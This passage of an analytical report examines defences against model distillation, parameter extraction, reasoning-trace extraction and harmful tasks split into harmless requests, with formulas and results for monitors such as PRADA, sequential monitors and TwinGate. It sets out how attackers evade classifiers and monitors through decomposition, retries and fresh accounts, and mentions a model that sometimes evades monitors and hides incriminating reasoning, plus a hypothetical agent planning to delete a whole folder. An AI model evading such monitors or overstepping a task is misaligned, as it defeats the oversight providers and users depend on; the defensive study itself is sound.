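weeks on average. For $\alpha = 1\%$ the numerator is 4.6, so an attack with $D = 1$ takes about five weeks to detect, and one with $D = 0.1$ takes 46. The Alibaba-linked campaign lasted just over six weeks, so a provider would have caught the first in time but not the second.

The queries are much more useful when the provider has already linked some of the accounts by other means. On its own, one of Khilar's monitors found groups made up almost entirely of the attacker's accounts, but these groups contained only 12% to 31% of the accounts in the campaign. When Khilar started with 30% of the accounts already known, as a provider might know them from a shared payment card, Khilar could use the queries to identify 96% to 100% of the whole network. That test used ideal thresholds and assumed that the provider knew how many accounts to look for, so a real investigation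 would probably find fewer.

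## Can these controls stop a model being copied through its answers?

Someone copying a model may want to reproduce the model itself or only its abilities. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) calls these goals fidelity and accuracy. A faithful copy gives the same answer as the original to every input, while an accurate copy only has to do as well at some kind of task. For example, an accurate copy of a chess program could play different moves as long as it won as often, but a faithful copy would repeat the original's moves, including its blunders.

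### Recovering parameters for $20

Carlini and colleagues recovered actual parameters from commercial language models. A language model ends by turning a list of $h$ numbers, which the rest of the model has computed from the prompt $p$, into a probability for each of the $l$ tokens in its vocabulary:

$$f(p) = \operatorname{softmax}(W \cdot g(p)).$$

Here $g(p)$ is the list of $h$ numbers, $W$ is a table of parameters with $l$ rows and $h$ columns, and softmax converts scores into probabilities. For under $20 in queries, the researchers recovered $W$ for ada and babbage, two small OpenAI models, apart from a mathematical transformation that can't be determined from the answers. They also learned $h$, which indicates a model's size. For the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo, they recovered only $h$, for under $200, and estimated that recovering $W$ would cost under $2,000.

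The table is a small part of a model, and nobody could run a copy from it alone. In LLaMA 65B, an open model with 65 billion parameters, $h$ is 8,192 and $l$ is 32,000, so $W$ contains 262 million parameters, or 0.4% of the total. Earlier researchers had recovered much simpler networks in full, but Carlini and colleagues explain that those methods don't work on commercial language models.

No realistic spending limit would have prevented a $20 attack. OpenAI's free tier currently has a limit of $100 a month, five times that amount. The attack depended instead on features that let developers see token probabilities and adjust token scores. Carlini and colleagues warned the companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

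### Why each query can look innocent

Distillation needs only a model's answers, which a provider has to give its customers. Anthropic published an example prompt similar to those it saw in the distillation campaigns it reported in February 2026. It asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with "complete and transparent reasoning". Any company analyzing data might make the same request, and a classifier that screens for harmful content correctly doesn't flag it.

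Evidence of copying appears only when hundreds of coordinated accounts send variations of the prompt tens of thousands of times, all about the same narrow skill. This focus is deliberate, because a developer can choose which skills to copy by choosing what to ask and how often, as CNAS explains.

Copiers may also want grades from a model rather than answers to use as training examples. Anthropic found that DeepSeek had Claude grade other answers against a set of criteria, and those grades could serve as rewards in training another model. A teacher who asks Claude to mark 30 essays sends similar queries. Copiers also buy access through resellers, and one reseller's network mixed their queries with those of unrelated customers, which makes even the repetition harder to detect.

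### Early defences: odd queries and puzzles

Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, built what they believed was the first general detector of model extraction. They worked on image classifiers, at a time when copiers typically had few real pictures and made artificial ones to send as queries. PRADA measures the distances $d_i$ between a customer's successive queries. It assumes that an ordinary customer's distances follow a bell curve and that artificial pictures disturb it. The Shapiro–Wilk statistic, a standard measure of how well numbers fit a bell curve, provides the test:

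$$w = \frac{\left(\sum_i a_i\, d_{(i)}\right)^2}{\sum_i (d_i - \bar d)^2},$$

where $d_{(i)}$ are the distances in order of size, $\bar d$ is their average and $a_i$ are fixed constants. A value close to 1 means a good fit, and a low value sets off an alarm. PRADA detected every earlier extraction attack that Juuti and colleagues tried, with no false alarms.

PRADA did less well in later studies. *ES Attack* (2020) reported that PRADA flagged none of 300,000 queries from a newer attack and was too slow for commercial use. *D-ADD* (2025) found that PRADA barely reacts to a copier who sends real pictures, even when 30% of them come from a different collection than the model's training pictures. Someone copying a language model could likewise send real text, which is plentiful. PRADA also analyzes each account separately, so later detectors, such as the one Khilar tested, compare groups of accounts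 with normal traffic.

Juuti and colleagues also found that a copier can train an accurate substitute from the classifier's labels alone. Hiding a model's probabilities therefore protects its parameters much better than its abilities.

Researchers also proposed proof-of-work schemes, in which the user's computer has to solve a puzzle before it receives an answer. The puzzle gets harder as the user's queries look more suspicious. Typically, the computer has to find a number that, when hashed together with the query, gives a result beginning with $k$ binary zeros. Finding one takes about $2^k$ tries, while checking it takes one.

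Suppose an ordinary user's puzzle takes a tenth of a second. Requiring ten more zeros makes it 1,024 times as hard, so a suspected copier waits about 100 seconds per query. For 16 million queries, roughly the total that Anthropic reported in February, the puzzles would take about 450,000 hours of processor time. At two cents an hour, the copier would pay $9,000, far less than the $160,000 the queries themselves would cost at one cent each. An honest customer wrongly suspected of copying would also wait 100 seconds for every answer. Charging money is simpler, and Anthropic now does so for some blocked queries.

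### How many examples does a copier need?

The evidence on this is thin. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) quotes DeepSeek as saying it collected "thousands" of examples to start training its R1 reasoning model. The quotation doesn't show whether those examples came from another company's model, and DeepSeek trained R1 much further afterwards. In the campaigns that Anthropic attributed to individual companies, each company collected between 150,000 and 13 million exchanges, which may be far more than it needed or fewer than it wanted.

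Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls quantity "a pretty crude way to measure impact". Researchers have often found that training on a stronger model's answers makes the student model worse, so a copier has to work out which answers help. A few thousand well-chosen examples may therefore help more than a million carelessly chosen ones.

To stop a copier with $A$ accounts from collecting $D$ examples, a lifetime budget must be below $D/A$ queries per account. The table gives this threshold for three values of $D$.

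| Examples wanted | One account | 100 accounts | 25,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 50 | less than 1 |
| 150,000 | 150,000 | 1,500 | 6 |
| 13 million | 13 million | 130,000 | 520 |

The programmer with five AI agents would use up most of these budgets within hours. A budget on all queries that is low enough to stop a small collection would therefore make the service useless. The figure of 25,000 accounts is about the number Anthropic attributed to the Alibaba-linked campaign. A budget on one valuable kind of output is more practical if most customers can do without that output.

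### Why companies protect the reasoning

Current models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before answering a hard question. This reasoning often contains steps that the final answer leaves out, which makes it valuable for training other models. OpenAI shows users only a summary of it.

*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article by 许 for the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports an Anthropic experiment that trained a student model on the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8. The student solved 80.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, when trained on the full reasoning, and 71.8% when trained on summarised reasoning.

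OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes a similar comparison, which 日本時事新聞 reported in detail. A model of the GPT-6 Astra class did programming tasks and defensive security work. OpenAI then trained two copies of one student model, one on the first model's exact reasoning and the other on the summaries that users see. Both students also had a little reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results on tasks it tries. ExploitBench tests how far a model can exploit known software flaws, and SEC-bench Pro also tests security skills. The allowance is the amount of reasoning a student could use, measured in weighted tokens.

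| Test | Reinforcement learning | Allowance | Summaries | Exact reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | before | 520,000 | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | after | 520,000 | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| ExploitBench | after | 16,000 | 18.0% | 13.6% |
| SEC-bench Pro | before | 520,000 | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | after | 520,000 | 30.6% | 38.4% |

Training on exact reasoning helped when the student model could reason at length. When it could reason only briefly, the student trained on summaries did better on ExploitBench. Reinforcement learning also raised the summary-trained student's score on SEC-bench Pro by 29 points, more than twice the advantage that exact reasoning had given before this step. A copier who gets only summaries can therefore make up much of the difference with further training, though this takes more computing power. OpenAI plans to repeat the comparison with other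 students and training methods.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI changed in late 2026

Both companies now combine barriers around the reasoning with action against accounts. 许 describes Anthropic's defence as three layers:

- **Access to reasoning.** API accounts created after 31 August 2026 can't edit the earlier part of a conversation with Claude Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5. Older models can't read newer models' reasoning, and only the organisation that made a request can use the reasoning that Claude Sonnet 5.5 produced for it.
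- **Classifiers.** A two-stage classifier detects and blocks attempts to extract reasoning. Unlike a content classifier, it looks for copying and not for harm.
- **A price for repeated attempts.** Accounts that keep trying get tighter usage limits. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for blocked requests, but only where the safeguard that blocked them has a false-positive rate below 0.1%.

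Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack starting. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that copiers now collect 90% to 99% less data. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company describing the amount of extracted reasoning as "10 to 100 times lower than it was before".

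The classifier wrongly blocks fewer than one legitimate request in a thousand. For the programmer who sends 14,400 queries a day, that could mean up to 14 mistaken blocks a day, all of which Anthropic would charge for. Anthropic acknowledges that this burdens honest customers. It also gave up what it calls meaningful revenue by blocking copiers, who had been paying for trillions of tokens, so a provider concerned only with this year's income would have reason not to block them.

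OpenAI uses attacks that worked in the past to train its models to recognise and refuse attempts to extract reasoning. Separate classifiers check the request, the output and the values that a model passes to outside tools, since reasoning could leak through those values without appearing in the answer. GPT-6.2 ties each piece of reasoning to the conversation that produced it, and if a developer changes an earlier message, OpenAI's system discards the reasoning that followed.

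OpenAI tested these defences with six attacker models. The attackers could adapt to the responses they received but saw only what an outside user would see. The table gives the attackers' average success rates.

| Target of the attack | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

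Outside the test, OpenAI detected several copying campaigns during the year, according to webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026). The company didn't publish a false-positive rate for its classifiers or for its weekly bans of thousands of linked accounts, so outsiders can't tell how much the improvement harmed honest users.

### Which controls produced the gains?

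A simple formula separates the contributions. Suppose a copier has $A$ accounts, each makes $r$ extraction attempts a minute, each lasts $t$ minutes before a ban, and a share $s$ of the attempts succeeds. The copier collects

$$H = A\,r\,t\,s$$

records of reasoning. Rate limits reduce $r$, and bans reduce $t$. Model training, classifiers and interface changes reduce $s$.

OpenAI's test measures $s$, the success rate, which fell by a factor of 270 for earlier requests and 25 for current ones. Neither figure is evidence about limits or bans. The model and its safeguards changed together, so the test also can't show how much of the improvement came from model training, classifiers or interface changes. OpenAI has begun to add some of the new safeguards to GPT-6 Astra, and testing that model again would show how much they achieve without the newer model.

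Anthropic's figure is closer to $H$, the amount that copiers actually collect, so it can include the effect of tighter limits and faster bans, but Anthropic gives only one range for the whole defence. Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, and some of the fall may come from copiers who moved to another company's models. It warns that attackers will turn to less protected models unless other companies adopt similar defences.

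The formula also shows how much the controls depend on each other. Anthropic's lowest standard tier allows 400,000 output tokens a minute for Claude Opus 5.5, enough for 40 reasoning records of 10,000 tokens each. Even if Anthropic banned each account after two hours, an account that made 40 attempts a minute would collect about 2,600 records at a 54% success rate, and a copier would need only two accounts to gather 5,000 examples. At a 0.2% success rate, each account would collect about ten records, and the copier would need 520 accounts.

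Phone verifications for 520 accounts would cost only $135 at the US price. The 2.5 million attempts would cost $25,000 at one cent each if the provider charged for failures as well as successes. If the provider also banned each account after five attempts, the copier would need 500,000 accounts, and verifying them would cost $130,000. Bans and charges are therefore much more effective when most attempts fail and the provider notices the failures.

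An average success rate can be misleading, however, because a copier who finds an approach that works most of the time will keep using it. For that copier, $s$ is far above 0.2% until the provider fixes the weakness. OpenAI advises other developers to record every successful attack and retry it after each update. Limits and bans reduce how much the copier can take before the weakness is fixed.

Most of these barriers protect only the reasoning. A copier who trains on final answers, or on the steps an agent takes, doesn't need to break them. Providers still rely mainly on linking and banning accounts to counter that kind of copying. They can also degrade the answers they give to suspected copiers, as the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend, but the agencies also report that Chinese companies run quality checks to detect such countermeasures.

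OpenAI also tightened its terms on 20 November. Customers may not use its models to create, grade or select training data for a competing model, even on someone else's behalf. This gives OpenAI clearer grounds for banning accounts that break the rule, but it still has to find them.

### What honest developers lose

The new interface rules affect developers who shorten or edit long conversations to save money. If their software replaces old messages with a summary, a GPT-6.2 model loses the reasoning that came after those messages and has to work it out again. 日本時事新聞 reports that this can raise costs, slow the answer and sometimes make it worse. OpenAI recommends adding to a conversation without changing what is already there, and offers its own tool that shortens conversations but preserves the later reasoning.

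O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, raises a more serious objection, that users pay for the reasoning and need it to follow what an AI agent is doing. Suppose an agent asked to remove duplicate photos plans to delete the whole folder because that would be faster. A user who can read this plan in the agent's reasoning can stop it in time, but one who sees only a summary about tidying the folder finds out afterwards.

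OpenAI does some of this supervision itself. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), it monitors all external use of GPT-6 Astra with tools, looking for signs that the model is acting against its instructions or its users' interests. But OpenAI doesn't know which photos the user wants to keep, and a company may not want to depend on its supplier to report the supplier's own failures.

Full reasoning is also an imperfect warning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade monitors when told to. OpenAI still monitors the full reasoning when it uses such models internally. This suggests that it finds the reasoning useful, which supports O’Shei's point.

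A provider could give customers back some of this oversight without releasing the reasoning. Customers could write rules, such as never deleting an original photo, and the provider could check the hidden reasoning against them and pause the agent when a planned step would break one. Customers would still have to trust the provider's check, and they couldn't look through the reasoning for problems their rules didn't cover.

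## Can these controls catch a harmful task split into harmless requests?

A jailbreak search usually fails many times before it succeeds, and copying a model takes thousands of answers. Task decomposition may need only one query for each part of the task, and the provider may be willing to answer them all. Harmful tasks in two test collections had about six or seven parts. Seven requests in a minute would be less than 0.2% of the 4,000 requests per minute that Anthropic's lowest standard tier allows, and they would also fit within a cap of twenty queries a month on a sensitive topic.

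A content classifier also has little evidence to use, because each request is harmless on its own. A school's homework assistant can refuse to write whole essays, but if it also refused outlines, facts and help with opening sentences, it would be useless for homework.

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) showed in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that the harmful part of a task may never reach the provider. They combined Claude 3 Opus, then a leading model, with Llama 2 70B, a weaker model that anyone could download. On a test that asked for code with a deliberate security flaw, the pair succeeded 43% of the time, while neither model alone succeeded more than about 3% of the time. Claude's answers were harmless, so a classifier that judged each of them correctly would have blocked nothing.

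Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, built 253 harmful tasks for AI agents, such as tampering with audit records. Leading agents refused the whole tasks at high rates but rarely refused the parts they were split into. Three content classifiers labeled about 97% of the parts harmless. If a task has six parts and the flags are independent, such a classifier would flag at least one part in about 17% of tasks.

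Attackers already split harmful tasks into harmless requests. Kothamasu and colleagues cite a 2025 hacking campaign against thirty targets, in which the attackers divided the work into phases and smaller tasks for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

### Reading the whole conversation

The obvious defence is to judge the requests together. In 2025, Yueh-Han and colleagues proposed sequential monitors, in which a language model rereads the requests in a conversation each time a new one arrives and estimates how likely they are to serve a harmful goal. The monitor can then assess a request for an opening sentence in light of earlier requests for an outline and facts on the same topic.

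*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) retested these monitors alongside others. It used 582 harmful and 583 harmless tasks, each split into a series of requests, and a language model wrote the agent's side of the conversation. A second version of each harmful conversation had harmless requests mixed in. The table shows how many harmful conversations each monitor flagged when limited to flagging at most 10% of the harmless ones.

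| What the monitor reads | Harmful conversations flagged |
|---|---|
| The agent's latest message only | 78% |
| All user messages and tool results so far (the simplest of Yueh-Han and colleagues' monitors) | 94% |
| The whole conversation so far | 96% |

Reading the history caught most of the attacks that the single-message monitor missed. Mixing in harmless requests lowered the share caught by only one to five percentage points.

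False alarms are the weak point of these monitors. At the 10% limit on false alarms, a provider with a million harmless conversations a day would flag up to 100,000 of them. Four of the nine versions of Yueh-Han and colleagues' monitor couldn't meet even that limit with the main test model. When Pramod and colleagues lowered the limit to 2%, most of the main monitors could meet it only by flagging nothing.

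Pramod and colleagues also measured when each monitor raised its first flag. They counted a flag as well timed if it came after the agent first committed to a harmful step but before it completed the whole task. The best monitor's first flag was well timed in 50% of harmful conversations, and the simplest sequential monitor's in 14%. Nearly all the other flags came too early. Of the 21 early flags the researchers inspected, 18 flagged preparation, such as drafting a fraudulent email that the agent hadn't yet sent. A provider that wants to prevent harm would often welcome a flag at that point, so the timing scores understate how useful the monitors are.

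More history can also make a monitor less accurate. *Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on records of AI agents making bank transfers. When the records exceeded about 30,000 tokens, standard monitors rated the harmless ones as more suspicious than the malicious ones. A long programming session can pass that length, so a provider can't simply give the monitor everything a customer has sent.

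A sequential monitor also starts again with an empty history whenever the attacker switches to another account.

### Matching requests without knowing who sent them

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for a provider that knows nothing about who sent each request. The monitor compares every new request with earlier requests from all users.

Two parts of one task may look unrelated, so ordinary similarity isn't enough to link them. A question about the price of bread in 1845 and a request for a dramatic first sentence could belong to the same essay. The researchers therefore trained an embedding model on thousands of harmful tasks that they had already split. Training gave the parts of each task similar vectors, whatever their topic, and moved the vectors of harmless requests away from them.

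TwinGate gives each request two vectors. An ordinary embedding model produces $s_t$, which reflects what the request says, and the specially trained model produces $z_t$, which reflects the harmful task it might belong to. The system then works in two steps:

1. If $s_t$ is almost identical to the vector of an earlier request, TwinGate repeats its decision on that request. This stops a popular harmless question from looking like an attack.
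2. Otherwise, it looks for the earlier request $j$ whose vector $z_j$ is most similar to $z_t$, and blocks the new request if

$$\max_j \langle z_t, z_j \rangle > \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold.

The system normally lets the first part of an attack through because it has no earlier request to match it with. On harmful tasks that it hadn't seen in training, it caught 77% while wrongly blocking fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. It stepped in at request 2.65 on average. Requiring three matching earlier requests instead of one cut the share caught to 51%. A sequential monitor that read a window of recent traffic wrongly flagged over 10% of harmless requests, though its designers meant it for single conversations, not a stream of requests from unrelated users.

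TwinGate was also effective against live attacks, reducing their success rate from 99% to 9%. Attackers who knew how it worked raised the rate only to 16% or 18%, and making more attempts barely helped them.

Memory limits how much past traffic TwinGate can check. One graphics processor with 40 gigabytes of memory holds about six million requests, or 100 minutes of traffic for a service receiving 1,000 requests a second. To save space, TwinGate merges similar old requests. It worked nearly as well with room for only a quarter of the traffic, even when Sun and colleagues spread the parts of each attack as far apart as possible.

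A match means only that two requests look like parts of the same harmful task, and they may come from two people who have never met. Sun and colleagues took their harmless requests from general collections and didn't select them to resemble the parts of the attacks. The low false-positive rate is therefore weak evidence that honest users who ask for the same things as an attacker won't be flagged.

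### Who puts the answers together?

Bowen Sun and Chaowei Xiao, two of TwinGate's designers, examined this problem with other colleagues in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*. The paper distinguishes two ways of grouping requests. A linkable group contains the requests a provider can connect, for example because they come from one account. An access coalition contains the requests whose answers end up with one party.

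Suppose one account asks the homework assistant for an outline, another asks for facts and another asks for an opening sentence. The accounts may belong to three pupils who each want a little help, or to one pupil who will paste the answers into a finished essay. If the accounts share no payment card, address or other link, the school sees the same requests in both cases, so any rule it follows must treat both cases alike.

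The researchers prove that this holds however cleverly the provider analyses the requests. Better embeddings or a summary of the traffic would be identical in both cases, because the provider computes them from the same text. Reading the model's answers before releasing them doesn't help either. The provider needs information from another source, such as evidence of who owns the accounts.

### What it costs to stop one attempt

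The study's first theorem gives the loss to honest users from stopping attacks when the provider can't tell an attacker's request from an honest request for the same thing. The provider can stop a task by withholding one necessary part. But it has to withhold that part from honest users too, so it affects them least by choosing the part that the fewest of them want.

Suppose 50 honest pupils want an outline, 30 want facts and 10 want an opening sentence. If the school refuses all opening sentences, it stops the essay writer and denies 10 honest requests. If it can accept only five denials on average, it can toss a coin to decide whether to apply the ban, which stops the essay writer half the time. The theorem proves that no other rule does better. For any number of tasks, the lowest possible attack success rate is

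$$\text{ASR}_{\min} = \max\left\{0,\; 1 - \frac{B}{D}\right\}.$$

Here $B$ is the number of honest requests that the provider is willing to block. To find $D$, the provider takes the least popular necessary part of each task and adds up the honest requests for those parts. In the example, $D = 10$. In the study's data, $D$ was 1,998 out of 11,393 honest requests, so stopping every attack would mean blocking 17.5% of them.

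Far fewer honest requests need to be denied if honest users keep returning from accounts that the provider recognises, while the attacker uses a new account for each request. The provider can then refuse the sensitive part to new accounts and still serve it to established ones. In the study's most favourable case, this stopped every attacker who tried only once and denied about 0.8% of honest requests. If honest users also come from new accounts, the share of honest requests denied goes back to 17.5%.

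### What retries change

The second theorem covers an attacker who can try again after a block. The lowest possible attack success rate becomes

$$\text{ASR}_{\min} = \max\left\{0,\; 1 - \frac{\beta}{d\,[R - (R-1)\beta]}\right\}.$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $\beta$ is the share of honest requests that the provider blocks, counting repeated requests separately.
- $R$ is the number of tries that each user gets at each part.
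- $d$ is the share of honest users who would lose out if the provider withheld the cheapest necessary part of every task.

The formula follows from counting blocked requests. Suppose the provider applies its ban with probability $x$. The ban stops an attacker only if it blocks all $R$ tries. Honest users who want the same part look the same, so they also make $R$ tries and get nothing. For every honest user who arrives, there are on average $Rdx$ blocked requests and $1 + (R-1)dx$ requests in total. The blocked share is therefore

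$$\beta = \frac{Rdx}{1 + (R-1)dx}.$$

Solving for $x$ gives the fraction in the formula, and the attack succeeds with probability $1 - x$.

The table shows the result when the provider blocks 1% of honest requests. The larger $d$ comes from one of the study's worked cases, and the smaller $d$ applies to the favourable case, where honest users have established accounts.

| Tries allowed | Attack success, $d = 0.0506$ | Attack success, $d = 0.008$ |
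|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0% |
| 2 | 90% | 37% |
| 16 | 99% | 92% |

With $d = 0.0506$ and one try, for example, the fraction is $0.01 / 0.0506$, or about 0.20, so the attacker has an 80% chance. With two tries, the provider can apply the ban only about half as often.

However, much of this increase comes from the way the formula counts harm to honest users. It treats somebody who makes 16 requests for the same thing and gets 16 refusals as 16 losses. If the provider instead counts the share $f$ of honest users who never get their answer, the same study derives

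$$\text{ASR}_{\min} = \max\left\{0,\; 1 - \frac{f}{d}\right\},$$

and the number of tries drops out. With $f = 1\%$ and $d = 0.0506$, attack success stays at 80% whether the attacker tries once or 16 times. Counting users seems fairer, because a person who gives up after several refusals has still lost only one answer. On that count, the theorem gives no reason to think that retries defeat a provider that consistently withholds the same part.

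Real monitors are less consistent than this, and retries help against them however one counts the harm. If a task has four parts and each request independently has a 50% chance of getting past the monitor, an attacker who tries each part once has a 6% chance of getting all four. The chance rises to 32% with two tries per part and 88% with five.

Attackers can also learn from whether the service allows or blocks each request. In the study's simulations, an attacker who learned only from this typically succeeded 99% of the time, compared with 47% for an attacker who used one fixed approach. The provider learns much less from a block, because it doesn't find out whether it stopped an attacker or an honest user.

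### Testing monitors against a perfect tracker

The theorems set limits on an ideal provider. To see how close real monitors come, the researchers built programming tasks with a harmful overall purpose, which they ran only in an isolated test environment. Commercial models had to refuse each task as a whole, and the attacker's own smaller model had to be unable to do it alone. A commercial model also had to answer every part, and the combined answers had to pass automatic tests.

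Of 491 candidate tasks, 262 qualified. In the other 229, the parts or the finished program didn't work, so splitting a task often fails even without a monitor. The main experiments used the 91 tasks that had at least ten matched honest requests for every part. These tasks had 365 parts and 11,393 matched honest requests in total.

The researchers compared nine monitors against a baseline with no defence. They wanted a monitor to deny at most 1% of the matched honest requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. No monitor stayed within both limits and kept the attack success rate low once attackers could retry. In the main test, the best monitor within the limits was a version of the sequential monitor, and 97.6% of attacks still got past it. On 11 new families of tasks, the same monitor let only 2.5% of attacks succeed, but it denied 65% of the matched honest requests.

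TwinGate blocked nothing at the setting chosen for it. In its original form, it processed only the first 64 tokens of each request, less than 5% of a typical one. It identified relevant requests better when it processed more of each one, but the researchers still found no setting that blocked attacks within both limits. The tasks also differed from the general harmful requests that TwinGate was trained on.

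These results may understate what monitors could do. The language models that judged the requests had just two billion parameters and read only the first 400 characters of each request. Almost all the matched requests began with background longer than that, so the judges rarely reached the actual question. A current model that read each request in full might do considerably better.

The most informative test avoids this problem. The researchers gave one tracker a perfect list of which part of a harmful task each request supplied. The tracker recorded the parts as users received them and blocked any request that would complete a task. The researchers then varied which requests it counted together.

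| Requests counted together | Attacks that succeeded | Matched honest requests denied |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 0% | about 22% |
| Each linkable group, when attackers use a new identity for every request | 100% | 0% |
| Each party that pools answers | 0% | 0% |

The 22% comes from a test with 21 tasks and 2,167 matched requests. When the tracker counts all traffic together, requests from three honest pupils can add up to the complete essay, and the tracker refuses the last pupil. Even a tracker that had the whole day's requests in advance would have to deny about 17%.

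When the tracker counts each identity separately, no identity completes a task, so it blocks nobody. To get the result in the last row of the table, the provider would need to know who pools the answers, which it can't see. The tracker interprets every request correctly in all three cases, so a better language model couldn't remove the difference between them.

### How far do the assumptions hold?

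Although 22% of matched requests would be denied, such requests may be a tiny share of everything a provider handles. In one of the study's traffic mixes, they made up 0.061% of harmless requests, and stopping every attack with the perfect tracker would block about 155 harmless requests in a million. The researchers warn that this way of counting can understate how much a tracker disrupts legitimate use.

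The overall share shows the provider how much business it would disturb, and the matched share shows people in the affected field how often they would be refused. For work with dangerous pathogens, a provider could accept the refusals and give approved scientists separate access, but it couldn't do the same for ordinary programming. A real provider would also lack the perfect list, because it can't know every harmful task or every way to split one.

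The amount of honest demand also matters a great deal, and the study had to construct it because public records of chatbot use don't show who combines answers. Language models wrote the matched honest requests. With only one of these per attack request, the sequential monitor held attack success to 40% with one try and stayed within both limits. With five tries, attack success rose to 84%. Providers could use their own logs to estimate how many honest customers want the parts of a given task.

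Some tasks contain a part that almost no honest user wants. The provider can block that part with almost no effect on honest users, and a content classifier may be able to do it without any memory of earlier requests. The theorems are discouraging only when every necessary part has plenty of honest uses. Programming fits this condition well because programmers constantly reuse small, general pieces of code. These experiments don't test whether the condition also holds for other kinds of harm, such as making a weapon.

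The assumption that each request comes from a new identity is realistic for a small attack. With no defence in place, an attack in the study took 3.45 requests on average, and verifying that many identities by phone would cost less than a dollar at US prices. A hacking campaign that runs for weeks needs many more requests, so its operators are more likely to reuse a payment card or an internet address.

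In the study, the provider must also decide on each request immediately. A real provider can investigate later, as Anthropic did with the 2025 hacking campaign, and may then have evidence from victims or other companies. A later ban can interrupt a campaign that is still running, but it comes too late for a task that needed only four answers.

### Measures that escape the argument

Reliably linking accounts would change the result most directly. If the provider could connect all of an attacker's accounts, it could track each customer's requests together without mixing in other customers' requests. But the links would have to be nearly complete. Suppose the provider links each account to the rest with an independent probability of 90%, and the attacker uses a separate account for each part of the task. If the provider blocks only after detecting every part, it would stop 66% of four-part attacks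 and only 28% of twelve-part attacks. It could block after detecting most of the parts, but it would then block more honest customers who need several of them.

Another approach is to make it harder to create new identities and retry. Raising the price of accounts does little by itself against an attack that needs only four of them. A waiting period may work better. If new accounts needed a month of ordinary use before they could ask about a sensitive topic, an attacker would have to prepare them in advance. If a blocked request also barred the account from that topic, each failed attempt would use up a month of preparation. Honest new users would also have to wait, and some would lose access by mistake.

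The provider can also limit what customers do with the answers. If an AI agent runs programs only on the provider's servers, an attacker has to combine the parts there, where the provider can inspect the finished program. A provider could also require a security company to prove that it controls a website before an agent will test the site for weaknesses. An attacker without that proof couldn't use the agent against someone else's site, no matter how many accounts had requested the parts. Neither measure helps when the answers are text that the attacker can copy and use elsewhere.

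## Do these controls fail independently of content classifiers?

When an attacker splits a harmful task across several queries, each query may be harmless on its own, leaving a content classifier nothing to detect. In a jailbreak, the request is harmful but the classifier misses it. Whether the provider's other controls then stop the attacker depends largely on what they share with the classifier. A cap on all queries still applies when the classifier misses an attack, but a ban that relies on the classifier's flags may never happen.

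### How often two layers fail together

Suppose a classifier misses a share $a$ of attacks and an account control misses a share $b$. The share that gets past both is

$$P(\text{both fail}) = ab + \rho\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)} .$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the two failures, which is 0 if they are independent and positive if the layers tend to miss the same attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) point out in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* that the formula is exact when both layers face the same inputs, since it only rearranges the definition of correlation.

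The table gives the result when each layer misses 5% of attacks.

| $\rho$ | Attacks that get past both | Share of the classifier's misses that the other layer also misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 1.2% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 5% | 100% |

If failures of the two layers have a correlation of 0.5, both layers fail together about ten times as often as they would if the failures were independent. The extra layer still stops nearly half of the attacks that the classifier misses.

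A low correlation can be misleading when one layer is much weaker than the other. If the classifier misses 5% of attacks and the account control misses 50%, $\rho$ can't exceed 0.23, even if the account control misses every attack that the classifier misses. The last column of the table is therefore a better guide to what a layer adds.

Wrongly assuming that layers fail independently matters more as the number of layers grows. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the example of ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. But if a single cause with a 1% probability disables all ten, the chance is at least 1%, a hundred million times higher.

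### What researchers have measured

No published study gives a joint failure rate for a content classifier and a separate account-level control. The closest measurements come from defenses whose layers all evaluate content.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested safeguards that check an AI agent's actions before they run. One was a fixed set of 174 text patterns, and the others were language models acting as judges. The test included 560 actions that the safeguards should have blocked.

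| Pair of layers | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and a language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two language models | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The formula gives a correlation close to zero for the first pair and about 0.43 for the second. Using judges from different companies reduced the overlap only slightly. These results are mildly encouraging for account controls because a query count, like a fixed rule, doesn't depend on a language model's judgment.

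However, only seven harmful actions got past both the rules and the model in the first pair. Yang concludes that the data show no sign of a link but don't establish independence. Also, no attacker adapted to the safeguards. Even an independent layer may not be much use, and the rules missed 53% of harmful actions from fields they weren't written for.

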